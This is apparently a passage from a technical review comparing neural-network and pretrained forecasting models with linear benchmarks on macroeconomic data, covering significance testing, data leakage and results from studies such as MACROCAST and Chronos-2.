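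Thielbar and Dickey's results show that when the curve and the linear path in this design slope the same way, they can partly replace each other, so the data cannot determine their separate coefficients. This is a bigger problem for interpretation than for forecasting. The design does make it easy to prevent iterated forecasts from exploding, which Thielbar and Dickey describe as a common fault of unrestricted networks. If $\rho$ is between 0 and 1, the forecasts eventually stay within $|\lambda|/(1-\rho)$ of the level $\alpha/(1-\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 2$, that distance is 10.

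Averaging several networks reduces the error that comes from random starting weights, but not the errors that all the networks learn from the same sample. The squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the average of the networks' squared errors. Suppose one network's estimation error equals 30 per cent of the noise variance, and 20 of those points come from the starting weights. If the starting-weight errors are independent across networks, averaging ten networks leaves 10 points from the short sample and 2 from the starting weights. Reducing the error from 30 to 12 per cent with data alone would take about two and a half times as many observations.

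Pooling adds real data by training one model on several related series. Beretta's third dataset has population, birth, death and migration figures for 50 high-income countries over 32 years, which gives 1,600 observations in total. Five years ahead, TiDE's error was 0.014 and the VAR's was 0.017. This was the only comparison in the study where a network beat the VAR. One year ahead, TiDE and the VAR tied. Beretta did not train the networks on single countries, so it is unclear how much pooling helped. Populations also change slowly and smoothly, unlike most macroeconomic series.

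Common shocks reduce the benefit of pooling. Suppose $N$ series follow the same one-lag autoregression for $T$ periods, and any two series have shocks with correlation $r$. For estimating the shared coefficient, the pooled data are worth about

$$\frac{NT}{1 + (N-1)r^2}$$

independent observations. With 50 countries and 32 years, that is 1,600 if the shocks are independent, about 300 if their correlation is 0.3, and about 120 if it is 0.5. Pooling also introduces bias if the countries follow different rules.

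A longer history has a similar drawback, because the economy may have followed a different rule in the past. Extending the record from 120 to 240 months cuts estimation error from 102 to 34 per cent of the noise variance for a model with 60 parameters, but only from 7 to 3 per cent for a model with 8. A linear model can therefore discard old data with little loss of accuracy, while a network may have to keep data from before the rule changed.

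## Networks trained on macroeconomic data

Nobody knows the true rule or the noise floor of an economy, so the only way to judge a network on macroeconomic data is to compare its forecasts with another model's for the same dates. In 1997, Norman Swanson and Halbert White forecast nine US variables and found that linear VARs often beat neural networks. In 1999, James Stock and Mark Watson compared 49 methods on 215 monthly US series. The best single method was a linear autoregression, but averaging its forecasts with those of other methods improved accuracy.

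Stock and Watson fixed the form of each model in advance, whereas Timo Teräsvirta, Dick van Dijk and Marcelo Medeiros chose it from the data. In 2005 they reported that, for 47 monthly series from the G7 countries, smooth transition models generally beat linear autoregressions, while neural networks had mixed results. In a 2011 review, Anders Kock and Teräsvirta found no overall winner. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, also describe the gains from nonlinear models in this period as limited.

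By contrast, Philippe Goulet Coulombe and colleagues concluded in 2022 that nonlinearity mattered most among four ingredients of machine learning, the others being shrinkage, the method for choosing settings, and the loss function. They found that nonlinearity improved forecasts mainly in times of high uncertainty and financial stress. Their nonlinear methods were mostly random forests and kernel ridge regressions, so the result is stronger evidence for nonlinear forecasting than for neural networks.

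### The Diebold–Mariano test

Macroeconomic contests often have only 50 or 60 forecast dates, so one model can beat another by luck. The usual check is the Diebold–Mariano test. Let $d_t$ be the linear model's squared error on date $t$ minus the network's. With $n$ dates and an average difference of $\bar d$, the test statistic is

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{V/n}}, \qquad V = \gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma_k ,$$

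where $\gamma_0$ is the variance of $d_t$ and $\gamma_k$ is its covariance with its own value $k$ periods earlier. A value above 1.96 means that the network is significantly more accurate at the 5 per cent level, and a value below −1.96 means the same for the linear model.

Even a perfect network would often fail this test. Suppose the linear model misses a nonlinear part $\delta_t$ whose variance is 10 per cent of the noise variance, and the network captures it without any estimation error. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the noise, then

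$$d_t = (\delta_t + \varepsilon_t)^2 - \varepsilon_t^2 = \delta_t^2 + 2\delta_t\varepsilon_t .$$

When both parts are Gaussian and independent, $d_t$ has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.65, in units of the noise variance. With 60 dates, the statistic averages about 1.2 and exceeds 1.96 only about one time in five. A 50% chance of a significant result requires about 160 dates, or 13 years of monthly forecasts and 40 years of quarterly ones.

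Persistence in $d_t$ further reduces the information in the sample. If successive values of $d_t$ have a correlation of 0.5 that fades geometrically, $V$ is three times $\gamma_0$, and 60 dates contain as much information as 20 independent ones. Forecasts for 12 months ahead usually have this problem, because two forecasts made a month apart share 11 months of shocks.

A single extreme quarter can also determine which model has the lower RMSE. Suppose two models have identical squared errors in every quarter except one, where they differ by $D$. Ignoring autocorrelation, the average difference and its standard error are both $D/n$, so the test statistic, which is their ratio, is exactly 1 however large $D$ is. With 51 quarters, one model would need the same advantage in at least four quarters for the statistic to exceed 1.96. A good forecast for the second quarter of 2020 can therefore give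 a model a much lower RMSE and still be weak evidence that the model is better.

### Replacing only the activation function

Chi and colleagues tested the effect of nonlinearity by making a network linear and leaving the rest of its design unchanged. They forecast the next month's change in the US unemployment rate from 130 monthly series starting in 1960. They chose the settings using forecasts for 1980 to 1999, ran the test on later forecasts up to 2024, and re-estimated the weights every month.

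Their networks have up to two hidden layers of two, four or eight units. The activation is a leaky ReLU,

$$\phi(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z \ge 0 \\ \alpha z & \text{if } z < 0 . \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is an ordinary ReLU, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ it bends only gently. With $\alpha = 1$ it is a straight line, which makes the whole network linear.

A linear network with hidden layers still differs from a ridge regression, because the penalty applies to the weights in every layer. With one input and one hidden unit, the coefficient $\beta$ is the product of two weights, $w$ and $v$, and the penalty is $\lambda(w^2 + v^2)$. For a given $\beta$, this penalty is smallest when the two weights are equal in size, and it then equals $2\lambda|\beta|$. The ridge penalty is $\lambda\beta^2$, which is much smaller when $\beta$ is close to zero. Removing the hidden layers would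 therefore have changed the shrinkage as well as the nonlinearity, while setting $\alpha$ to 1 changes only the nonlinearity.

The forecasts are quantiles of the distribution of outcomes. The 0.95 quantile, for example, is the value that the outcome should exceed only 5 per cent of the time. A quantile forecast $q$ for an outcome $y$ has the loss

$$\tau\max(y-q,\,0) + (1-\tau)\max(q-y,\,0) .$$

For the median, $\tau = 0.5$ and the loss is half the absolute error. For $\tau = 0.95$, a forecast that is too low adds 19 times as much to the loss as one that is too high by the same amount.

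Chi and colleagues measured a model's complexity by how much its fitted forecasts varied over the first training sample. On their scale, 0 is a constant forecast and 1 is a model without shrinkage. The best models mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.3. The table shows the loss in the test period relative to the loss from using the historical quantile as a constant forecast.

| Quantile | Network, complexity 0.2 | Linear, complexity 0.2 | Network, no shrinkage | Linear, no shrinkage |
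|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.82 | 1.73 |
| 0.10 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.43 | 1.28 |
| 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 1.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 1.30 | 1.28 |

With shrinkage, the two models' losses differ by less than 3 per cent at every quantile except 0.90, where the linear model's loss is 8 per cent lower. Removing the shrinkage raises the network's loss at the median from 6 per cent below the constant forecast's to 50 per cent above it, and the linear model's to 13 per cent above it.

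The upper quantiles matter most to the case for networks because they describe sharp rises in unemployment, and economists expect nonlinearity in recessions. These quantiles are also the most predictable. At the 0.95 quantile, the network's gain over the constant forecast is 29 per cent, or about 2.2 standard errors, while its gain at the median is only about 1.2 standard errors. But the linear model predicts the 0.95 quantile just as well. One reason may be that it has separate coefficients for each quantile, so even without a nonlinear activation, bad news can raise the predicted risk of a large increase in unemployment without changing the median much.

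The networks were very small, and validation could select $\alpha = 1$ for the flexible model too. Similar losses therefore mean that validation found no useful nonlinearity in networks of this size. A larger network might capture some, but it would also need more shrinkage. Chi and colleagues used revised data and did not include a VAR. Their linear and nonlinear forecasts were nearly identical for unemployment a year ahead and for industrial production, but they published only charts for those comparisons.

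They also found that forecasts from models trained on squared error became erratic after the pandemic began, while median forecasts stayed plausible. Squared error gives extreme months heavy weight, so a network trained to minimize it fits April 2020 at the expense of ordinary months.

### Inflation, production and interest rates after 2019

Chen and Wang compared two small transformers with a LASSO on US inflation, industrial production growth and the federal funds rate. The LASSO is a linear model that penalises the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients and so sets many of them to exactly zero. It uses 24 months of all three series and has a separate equation for each forecast horizon.

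The first transformer, described as unpatched, reads the three series together, month by month. The second splits the same 24 months into two 12-month blocks, or patches, and processes each series separately, so it cannot use one series to forecast another. The table shows each transformer's RMSE on 2020–2024 outcomes divided by the LASSO's.

| Series | Months ahead | Unpatched transformer | Patched transformer |
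|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1 | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| Inflation | 3 | 1.17 | 0.92 |
| Inflation | 6 | 1.24 | 0.98 |
| Inflation | 12 | 1.26 | 1.01 |
| Production growth | 1 | 1.20 | 0.97 |
| Production growth | 3 | 1.31 | 0.88 |
| Production growth | 6 | 1.75 | 0.94 |
| Production growth | 12 | 2.62 | 0.99 |
| Interest rate | 1 | 1.00 | 2.53 |
| Interest rate | 3 | 0.92 | 1.59 |
| Interest rate | 6 | 0.84 | 1.25 |
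| Interest rate | 12 | 0.88 | 1.17 |

Either the patched or the unpatched transformer had the lowest error in 10 of the 12 rows, but the LASSO was the most accurate on average. Its average RMSE relative to persistence was 0.795, compared with 0.926 for the unpatched transformer and 0.987 for the patched one. Each transformer failed badly on at least one series, while the LASSO never did. A forecaster who used the patched transformer for inflation and production and the unpatched one for interest rates would have beaten the LASSO, but nobody could have known in 2019 to choose that combination.

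The failures probably stem more from how the models treat the latest observation than from nonlinearity. The patched transformer forecasts the level of each series directly. The federal funds rate changes little in most months, so a persistence forecast is hard to beat one month ahead, and a model that has to reconstruct the level from scratch is at a disadvantage.

The unpatched transformer forecasts a change and adds it to the latest value, which suits interest rates much better than production growth. Industrial production fell by about 13 per cent in April 2020, an annualised rate of roughly −170 per cent on Chen and Wang's logarithmic scale. A forecast that starts from this value has to cancel almost all of it. A linear model can do so with a coefficient near −1 on the latest value, however extreme that value is. A network trained on ordinary months may not extend this linear relationship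 so far beyond its training data. With 49 forecasts at the 12-month horizon, a single miss of 170 points would by itself give an RMSE of 24, and the unpatched transformer's RMSE was 29.

Chen and Wang also scored the same forecasts on 2021–2024 outcomes alone. The LASSO averaged 0.821, the unpatched transformer 0.896 and the patched transformer 1.052. The ranking was the same, but the gap between the unpatched transformer and the LASSO shrank by nearly half. The pandemic still affects this comparison, since the 12-month forecasts for 2021 start from 2020 data.

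The patched transformer had the lower validation loss of the two, at 0.255 against 0.303. The validation criterion may explain the reversal, because it divided each error by the standard deviation of the series in the training data, which for interest rates is several percentage points. A one-month error of 0.6 points is small on that scale but very large compared with the error of a persistence forecast.

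Chen and Wang searched 192 configurations before choosing the patched model, using only data from before 2020. They call the extension exploratory because they had already seen the first transformer's test results. They ran no significance tests. Each horizon has 49 to 60 forecast dates, most of them affected by the pandemic or the inflation that followed, so gains of a few per cent on one series are weak evidence for either side.

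### From simulated factors to US data

*A Nonlinear Target-Factor Model with Attention Mechanism for Mixed-Frequency Data* (Brini and Seregina, 2026) tests the same kind of network on simulated series and then on US data, so it shows more directly whether gains on simulated data carry over to real data. The model is a transformer that takes monthly and quarterly series together as input, condenses them into a few common factors, and forecasts the target from those factors.

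In the simulations, a few hidden factors follow a linear VAR and drive 30 high-frequency and 5 low-frequency series. The factors affect the series linearly in one design and through 6 or 12 bell-shaped functions in the others. Each record has 5,000 periods, with the first 4,000 used for training. The table shows RMSEs averaged over 100 records. MIDAS (mixed data sampling) is a linear regression that uses the high-frequency data directly.

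| Model | Linear | Mildly nonlinear | Highly nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.178 | 1.223 | 1.368 |
| Same transformer without nonlinear activations | 1.192 | 1.240 | 1.401 |
| MIDAS | 1.224 | 1.302 | 1.421 |
| Autoregression | 1.367 | 1.341 | 1.543 |

The transformer had the lowest error in every comparison, but mostly for reasons other than its nonlinear activations. These lowered its error by 1.2 per cent in the linear design and by 2.3 per cent in the highly nonlinear one. Its lead over MIDAS was about the same in both designs, at 3.8 per cent in the linear one and 3.7 per cent in the highly nonlinear one. Much of that lead must come from better estimation, since the MIDAS regression had no shrinkage. Even without nonlinear activations, the transformer is not fully linear, because its attention weights still depend on the data.

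For the US test, Brini and Seregina used 48 monthly and quarterly series from the FRED databases to forecast 13 quarterly variables one quarter ahead. They trained the models on the first 80 per cent of the record, a little over 200 quarters, and tested them on about 50 quarters from June 2012 to March 2025. The transformer had the lowest RMSE on six of the 13 variables, MIDAS on four, boosted decision trees on two and an autoregression on one. An ordinary feedforward network did not have the lowest RMSE on any variable. Its error on the consumer spending price index was about 30 times the autoregression's, so the network had probably not trained properly.

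The benchmarks were weak and did not include a VAR or a linear regression with shrinkage. The autoregression made all its forecasts from the end of the training period, so for most of the test period it predicted values near the historical average. Before the pandemic, it still had the lowest RMSE on four of the 13 variables. If the MIDAS regression used four lags of all 48 series, it had almost as many coefficients as training quarters. The transformer and MIDAS were also given data from the first two months of the quarter they were forecasting, while the other models used data only up to the previous quarter.

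The pandemic reversed several rankings. The table gives RMSEs in percentage points for forecasts up to June 2019 and for the whole test period. The last column gives the Diebold–Mariano statistic for the whole period, where positive values favour the transformer.

| Variable | Transformer, to June 2019 | MIDAS, to June 2019 | Transformer, whole test | MIDAS, whole test | DM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
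| GDP | 0.36 | 0.78 | 1.35 | 1.16 | −0.74 |
| Consumer spending | 0.14 | 0.31 | 1.40 | 0.46 | −1.42 |
| Private investment | 1.99 | 3.81 | 2.86 | 8.38 | 1.24 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.13 | 0.09 | 1.42 | 0.15 | −1.27 |
| Consumer spending prices | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 3.62 |

Before the pandemic, the transformer's error on consumer spending was less than half that of MIDAS, but over the whole test it was three times that of MIDAS. On unemployment, the transformer's error was more than nine times as large as that of MIDAS, yet the Diebold–Mariano statistic was only −1.27. That is close to −1, the value it would take if a single quarter accounted for almost all of the difference in error.

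MIDAS probably did well on unemployment because its inputs included employment and the labour force for the first two months of the quarter, which together determine the unemployment rate. A linear approximation to that relationship still works reasonably well at extreme values. The transformer had the same data but missed the 2020 jump, which lay far outside its training range. The monthly inputs also included consumer spending itself, which would help MIDAS forecast it in the same way.

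The transformer was significantly better than MIDAS at the 5 per cent level in only two of the 13 comparisons, both on price indices. It was significantly better than the autoregression in only one, again on consumer spending prices. No rival was significantly better than the transformer on any variable.

Brini and Seregina also tested the transformer on the US data without its nonlinear activations. The full transformer was more accurate than this version on eight of the 13 variables and less accurate on four, with one tie. Some of the differences were large, with the full transformer's error 37 per cent lower on private investment and 35 per cent lower on consumer spending prices. It would be strange for nonlinearity to help so much more on 200 quarters of real data than on thousands of simulated periods designed to be nonlinear.

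Tuning is a likelier explanation. Brini and Seregina ran 500 trials to choose the full transformer's settings. For the altered versions, they kept its architecture and ran only a small search over two training settings. On the consumer price index, the version without nonlinear activations had the same RMSE as the autoregression in every period, to the published precision. Three other altered versions, including one without attention, had the same RMSE over the whole test. These four versions had probably learned little more than the average, so the comparisons measure failed training more than the value of nonlinearity. Chi and colleagues' comparison is more reliable because they matched the complexity of the linear and nonlinear models.

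### Gains in crises and in the tails

A flexible model that only matches a linear one on average could still be worth using if it forecasts better in crises, as several nonlinear VARs have. Todd Clark, Florian Huber and colleagues (2023) replaced the linear equations of a VAR with Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), which add up many small decision trees. This improved forecasts of US variables overall and in the tails. Huber and colleagues (2023) used the same idea for four euro area economies during the pandemic and reported large gains over a linear VAR.

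A tree's forecast is roughly an average of past outcomes, so an extreme input cannot push it far beyond the range of those outcomes. This prevents absurd forecasts after a month like April 2020, but it also means that trees cannot predict a record fall.

Neural networks have a less consistent record. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) compared them with an autoregression, linear factor and ridge models, decision trees and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects predictions from dozens of economists. The targets were US GDP growth, unemployment, inflation and housing starts, and the predictors came from the quarterly FRED-QD database. The main test covered 2007 to 2019, including the financial crisis.

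His standard network had three hidden layers of 400 units each. It was among the most accurate models for GDP one quarter ahead, behind a kernel ridge regression, but two quarters ahead it was worse than an autoregression with four lags. On unemployment, its mean squared error was about a fifth lower than the autoregression's two and four quarters ahead. These results are more favourable to networks than those of Chi and colleagues, although other nonlinear methods improved more on the autoregression. A mixture of boosted trees and linear terms halved the error two quarters ahead.

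Goulet Coulombe also measured how reliable these gains were, using the Sortino ratio from finance. He divided each model's average gain over the benchmark by the typical size of its losses to the benchmark. For unemployment four quarters ahead, a random forest and the network had similar average gains (20 and 18 per cent), but their ratios were 4.8 and 0.5. The network occasionally failed badly, which is a serious fault in a model meant to help in crises.

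The Hemisphere Neural Network, which Goulet Coulombe had developed earlier, has a more restricted design and did better. It has separate parts for long-run inflation expectations, short-run expectations, the output gap (how far output is from its sustainable level) and commodity prices. Before the pandemic, it matched the professional forecasters' average accuracy on inflation and was more reliable. From 2021, it kept an advantage over the benchmark when most machine learning models lost theirs. But the later test covers only 14 quarters, so even without autocorrelation, the average gain must exceed half a standard deviation of the quarterly gains to be significant. Goulet Coulombe treats the results for this period as suggestive.

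Montes-Galdón (2026), in *Deep-π*, applied an even tighter restriction to the same inflation surge. His network does not forecast inflation directly. It reads 122 series from FRED-MD and produces a number $\tau_t$ that moves an underlying trend $\pi_t^*$:

$$\pi_t^* = \theta\,\pi_{t-1}^* + (1-\theta)\,\tau_t .$$

Inflation then follows an autoregression around this trend. Because $\theta$ is close to 1, even a badly wrong $\tau_t$ changes the forecast only slowly.

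He re-estimated the model every month from December 2020 to November 2023. Its forecasts were more accurate than those of a random walk and of a standard model in which unexplained shocks move the trend. Early in 2021, the professional forecasters expected inflation of 2.2 per cent over the next year, while the version of the network he trained for that horizon predicted close to 4 per cent. Actual inflation was 7.3 per cent. The professionals were quicker than the network to predict that inflation would fall again.

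A linear version of the model followed the same path but was noisier and gave less accurate probability forecasts. This is some evidence for nonlinearity, but replacing the network with a single linear layer may also have changed the shrinkage. The 36 months of forecasts cover only one rise and fall of inflation. An ordinary autoregression, which used none of the 122 indicators, gave point forecasts about as accurate as the network's. The network's clearest advantage was in describing the range of likely outcomes over the next year.

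## Pretrained networks on macroeconomic data

A pretrained forecaster is hard to test fairly on past macroeconomic data. A VAR estimated on data up to 2006 contains no information about the 2008 crisis, but a network released in 2024 may have been trained on data from those months, so an accurate forecast of 2008 could come partly from memorized data.

### Leakage through training data and revisions

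Macroeconomic tests of pretrained forecasters risk using data the models were trained on. Carriero and colleagues compared six pretrained forecasters on FRED-MD and found that three of them (Lag-Llama, Moirai and TTM) had trained on a public collection that includes much of FRED-MD. Other fields have the same problem. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, cite a count of 401 datasets used to test 22 pretrained forecasters, of which only about 6 per cent had never appeared in any model's training data.

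Data revisions also cause leakage. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, give the example of GDP growth, where revisions to the first estimate average more than one percentage point at an annual rate. A network trained on revised figures learns how the final numbers relate to one another, but a forecaster has only preliminary numbers to give it. If the preliminary figures contain more measurement error, the best coefficient on them is smaller, as in the earlier example of a noisy autoregression. Training on revised data can therefore improve a model's results in tests on revised data but make its forecasts worse in real use.

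Retraining a large network for every past date would take too much computation, so Carriero and colleagues gave the linear models the same unfair advantage by estimating a Bayesian VAR and a factor model on data up to December 2022 and then "forecasting" 1985 to 2019. These models had been about as accurate as the best pretrained ones without hindsight, and were clearly more accurate with it.

This experiment probably helps the linear models more than leakage helps a pretrained network, because the months being forecast are a large part of the linear models' estimation sample but a tiny part of the network's training data. For a linear model with 60 effective parameters and 750 months of data, the least-squares formula gives an expected squared error about 9 per cent above the noise variance on new months, but 8 per cent below it on the months used for estimation. Including the forecast months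 in the estimation sample therefore lowers the model's RMSE by about 8 per cent. Even a quarter of that reduction would be as large as many of the gains that studies report for pretrained models.

### A network trained on past vintages

MACROCAST avoids leakage by using only simulated series and data that forecasters had at the time. It is a recurrent network with about one million parameters, compared with 120 million in Chronos-2. As each month's data $x_t$ arrive, it updates an internal state $H_t$ and computes its forecasts from that state:

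$$H_t = A(x_t)H_{t-1} + B(x_t)x_t, \qquad \hat y_t = g(H_t, x_t).$$

If $A$ and $B$ were constant and $g$ were linear, this would be a linear reservoir, which Bollt showed to be a VAR. The network is nonlinear because $A$ and $B$ change with the data and $g$ need not be linear.

Pretraining took about 28 hours on one graphics processor and used some ten million purely artificial series, with trends, cycles, sudden breaks, isolated spikes and switches between calm and volatile periods. Carriero and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, training it further on series closer to the target. They fine-tuned it separately for each monthly vintage of FRED-MD, always starting from the same pretrained weights. Each run took nine minutes and used 2,100 panels of 400 months generated from that vintage alone.

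| How they generated the panels | Number |
|---|---|
| Joining random stretches of the real record | 900 |
| Simulating a two-lag autoregression for each series | 400 |
| Simulating a factor model | 300 |
| Simulating Bayesian VARs for groups of similar series | 300 |
| Simulating a Bayesian VAR for all the series | 200 |

There is still a little hindsight in the setup, because the rules for making each series stationary come from a 2016 study that used the full revised record, and the types of artificial series come from recent research. Neither gives the network any future values.

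The test covered 123 series and about 300 forecast dates, from August 1999 to December 2024. The researchers scored each forecast against the figure published about six months after the target month, and left out forecasts for the first half of 2020. The table shows each model's median RMSE across the series, relative to an autoregression with one lag.

| Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
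|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACROCAST | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| Factor model | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.007 |
| Bayesian VAR | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |

MACROCAST beat the autoregression in about 80 per cent of all combinations of series and horizon, and for 86 per cent of the series one month ahead. The Bayesian VAR beat the autoregression for 53 per cent of the series one month ahead and for only 17 per cent at 12 months. MACROCAST also had fewer large failures, with an error more than 10 per cent above the autoregression's for only about 1 per cent of the series one month ahead.

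Most of the gains were small. One month ahead, MACROCAST improved significantly on the autoregression for more than half of the series, in a one-sided Diebold–Mariano test at the 10 per cent level. No other model reached that share, and neither did MACROCAST at three months or more. About 10 per cent of the series would pass such a test even if there were no real gains. The tests compare each model only with the autoregression, so they do not show that MACROCAST is better than the Bayesian VAR or Chronos-2. MACROCAST's median is at most 0.6 per cent below that of Chronos-2, and Chronos-2 was more accurate three and six months ahead on a smaller set of 18 headline indicators.

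The medians also hide large differences between series. These are the relative RMSEs one month ahead for four important ones.

| Series | MACROCAST | Chronos-2 | Bayesian VAR | Factor model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 0.747 | 0.849 | 0.855 | 0.873 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.958 | 0.811 | 0.814 | 0.938 |
| Industrial production | 0.987 | 1.011 | 0.962 | 0.967 |
| Federal funds rate | 0.863 | 0.874 | 1.557 | 1.576 |

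The Bayesian VAR was much better than MACROCAST on unemployment and slightly better on industrial production, but it failed on the federal funds rate. Carriero and colleagues attribute this failure to the standard FRED-MD transformations, which turn interest rates into monthly changes. The VAR also used six lags of every available series, and the study did not include a smaller VAR. In their earlier comparison, covering 1985 to 2019, a similar Bayesian VAR had a median of 0.983 one month ahead and 0.970 three months ahead. MACROCAST's lead therefore partly reflects the VAR's poor result.

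### Better estimation or nonlinearity?

MACROCAST's success does not show that the economy is nonlinear in ways that improve forecasts, since 1,200 of its 2,100 fine-tuning panels come from linear models, for which the best forecast is a linear function of the past. The network only has to identify which kind of model produced the data, or average the models' forecasts when the kind is unclear. Such averages often forecast well, as Stock and Watson found in 1999.

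The VARs used to simulate the panels also differ from the benchmark VAR that MACROCAST was compared with. They have two lags and strong, fixed shrinkage, whereas the benchmark has six lags and shrinkage chosen from the data. If the smaller VARs forecast better, MACROCAST could beat the benchmark just by imitating them. Averaging the forecasts of the models that generated the panels would test this explanation with little computation, but the study did not include that comparison.

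The network could still learn nonlinear behaviour from the artificial series or the 900 panels of rearranged real data. These panels join stretches of two to eight years, so they preserve any nonlinear behaviour within a stretch. Fine-tuning another copy of the network on the linear panels alone would show how much the real stretches add.

Carriero and colleagues see signs of nonlinearity in the timing of the gains. MACROCAST outperformed the autoregression most around the 2001 recession and the 2008–2009 crisis, especially for employment, unemployment and the federal funds rate. It had little or no advantage in calm expansions, and its federal funds rate forecasts worsened relative to the autoregression's when the Federal Reserve raised rates steadily in 2022 and 2023. But the autoregression uses only the latest value of a single series, so even a linear model with more information should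 beat it in a recession.

Extra lags alone can produce a gain this large. Suppose a series is the sum of a slow-moving signal, with a monthly autocorrelation of 0.95, and independent measurement noise with half the signal's variance. The best linear forecast from the whole past then has an RMSE 9 per cent below that of a one-lag autoregression. Plotting MACROCAST's lead over the Bayesian VAR through time would test for nonlinearity better than plotting its lead over the autoregression.

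### Adding a pretrained model to a Bayesian VAR

A forecaster can also use a pretrained model to correct a VAR instead of replacing it. Carriero and colleagues fitted a Bayesian VAR, gave its past residuals to a pretrained model, and added the model's forecast of the next residual to the VAR's forecast. The table covers 120 series from 1985 to 2019 and shows all errors relative to those of a one-lag autoregression. The neural autoregression is the small network described at the start.

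| Model | Median, 1 month | Worst series, 1 month | Median, 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian VAR | 0.983 | 1.158 | 0.970 |
| Moirai | 0.999 | 1.436 | 0.978 |
| Bayesian VAR with Moirai | 0.973 | 1.139 | 0.960 |
| TimesFM | 1.014 | 1.482 | 0.980 |
| Bayesian VAR with TimesFM | 0.980 | 1.150 | 0.956 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.945 | 1.101 | 0.937 |
| Neural autoregression | 0.988 | 1.910 | 0.991 |

Combining the pretrained models with the VAR gave lower median errors than either gave alone, but the improvement over the VAR was only about 1 per cent or less one month ahead and had almost disappeared at twelve months. The VAR helped the pretrained models more by reducing their largest errors. Moirai's largest relative error fell from 1.436 to 1.139, close to the VAR's.

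Carriero and colleagues suggest that the pretrained models pick up nonlinear behaviour that the VAR misses. Shrinkage offers a simpler explanation. Rearranging the formula for the Bayesian estimate gives

$$X'(Y - X\bar\Phi) = \Omega_0^{-1}(\bar\Phi - \Phi_0) .$$

The left side measures how strongly the residuals move with the lagged values. It is zero for least squares, but with shrinkage it is zero only when the estimate equals the prior mean. The residuals of a Bayesian VAR can therefore contain linear patterns that another model could forecast. Some of these are chance patterns that the prior correctly kept the model from fitting, but others may be real. A small autoregression fitted to the same residuals would show how much of the gain requires a pretrained network.

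The study also reports that the VAR and the pretrained models do well on different series. The correlation between the relative errors of the VAR and TimesFM across the 120 series was only 0.07 one month ahead and 0.59 six months ahead. These correlations are useful for choosing a model for each series, but the gain from averaging the two models' forecasts depends on whether they make their mistakes in the same months, which the correlations do not measure.

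Chronos-2 had the lowest median error at every horizon, even without a VAR. Its training data are largely synthetic, which reduces the risk of leakage. But it was released in 2025, after the test period ended, so the comparison does not show how well it would have done in real time. In the later test on data vintages, its median gain over the autoregression one month ahead was 2.3 per cent, down from 5.5 per cent. The two tests cover different periods and treat the data differently, so leakage may not be the reason for the drop.

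### Crises and fine-tuning

If pretrained models owe their advantage to nonlinearity, that advantage should be largest in crises. Carriero and colleagues report that Guerron-Quintana, Kumar and Liang (2026) found this when comparing Chronos-2 with Bayesian VARs on small, medium and large sets of FRED-MD series. Chronos-2 was also more accurate on average. This is the most direct evidence here for the third view, because the benchmark was a multivariate linear model with shrinkage. However, leakage could also produce the pattern, since crises are distinctive and a network could recognise one if its training data included the same months.

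Guerron-Quintana and colleagues also found that fine-tuning Chronos-2 on a short macroeconomic sample usually made its forecasts worse. They attribute this to overfitting, with the network learning the peculiarities of the sample and losing some of the general patterns from pretraining. Carriero and colleagues found only marginal gains from fine-tuning TimesFM and Moirai on FRED-MD data. MACROCAST was fine-tuned on thousands of simulated panels instead of a single real one, which may be why its fine-tuning worked better. But the MACROCAST study did not report the network's accuracy before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much this step contributed.

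The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, took a similar approach with BISTRO, a transformer introduced in March 2026. BIS researchers fine-tuned it on the bank's own macroeconomic data. Carriero and colleagues report that BISTRO correctly forecast that the 2021 inflation surge would persist, when many forecasters had expected it to fade. They also note that BISTRO does not avoid both kinds of leakage. The inflation result, like those for Deep-π on the same surge, concerns a single episode.

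### Short simulated series

Simulated data remove the risk that a network has trained on the test series. Ebrahim and colleagues used them to test TimesFM-3, a network with 330 million parameters that Google released in August 2026. They generated 200 series for each combination of nine kinds of process and four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), or 7,200 in all. Each model forecast the next 12 values. The researchers fixed the design and the main tests before producing any forecasts.

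The classical models included automatic ARIMA, which chooses the lag orders of an ARIMA model, and exponential smoothing, which forecasts from weighted averages that favour recent values. The score is a model's average absolute error divided by that of a naive forecast within the training data. The naive forecast repeats the latest value, or the value from a year earlier if the series is seasonal. Each cell gives the score of TimesFM-3, then that of automatic ARIMA.

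| Process | 24 observations | 48 observations | 200 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression with one lag | 1.417 / 1.485 | 1.381 / 1.415 | 1.254 / 1.266 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 1.321 / 2.284 | 1.295 / 1.014 | 1.161 / 0.886 |
| Sudden shift in level | 0.807 / 0.802 | 0.825 / 0.925 | 0.844 / 0.833 |
| S-shaped growth | 1.142 / 1.083 | 0.751 / 1.076 | 0.933 / 0.994 |

TimesFM-3 had the lowest error in 16 of the 36 combinations of process and series length, and a classical method did in the other 20. TimesFM-3 was significantly more accurate than automatic ARIMA in 11 combinations, significantly less accurate in 9, and not significantly different in 16. On S-shaped growth, which is nonlinear, it had a clear advantage with 48 observations but not with 24, so a shorter record did not always favour the pretrained model.

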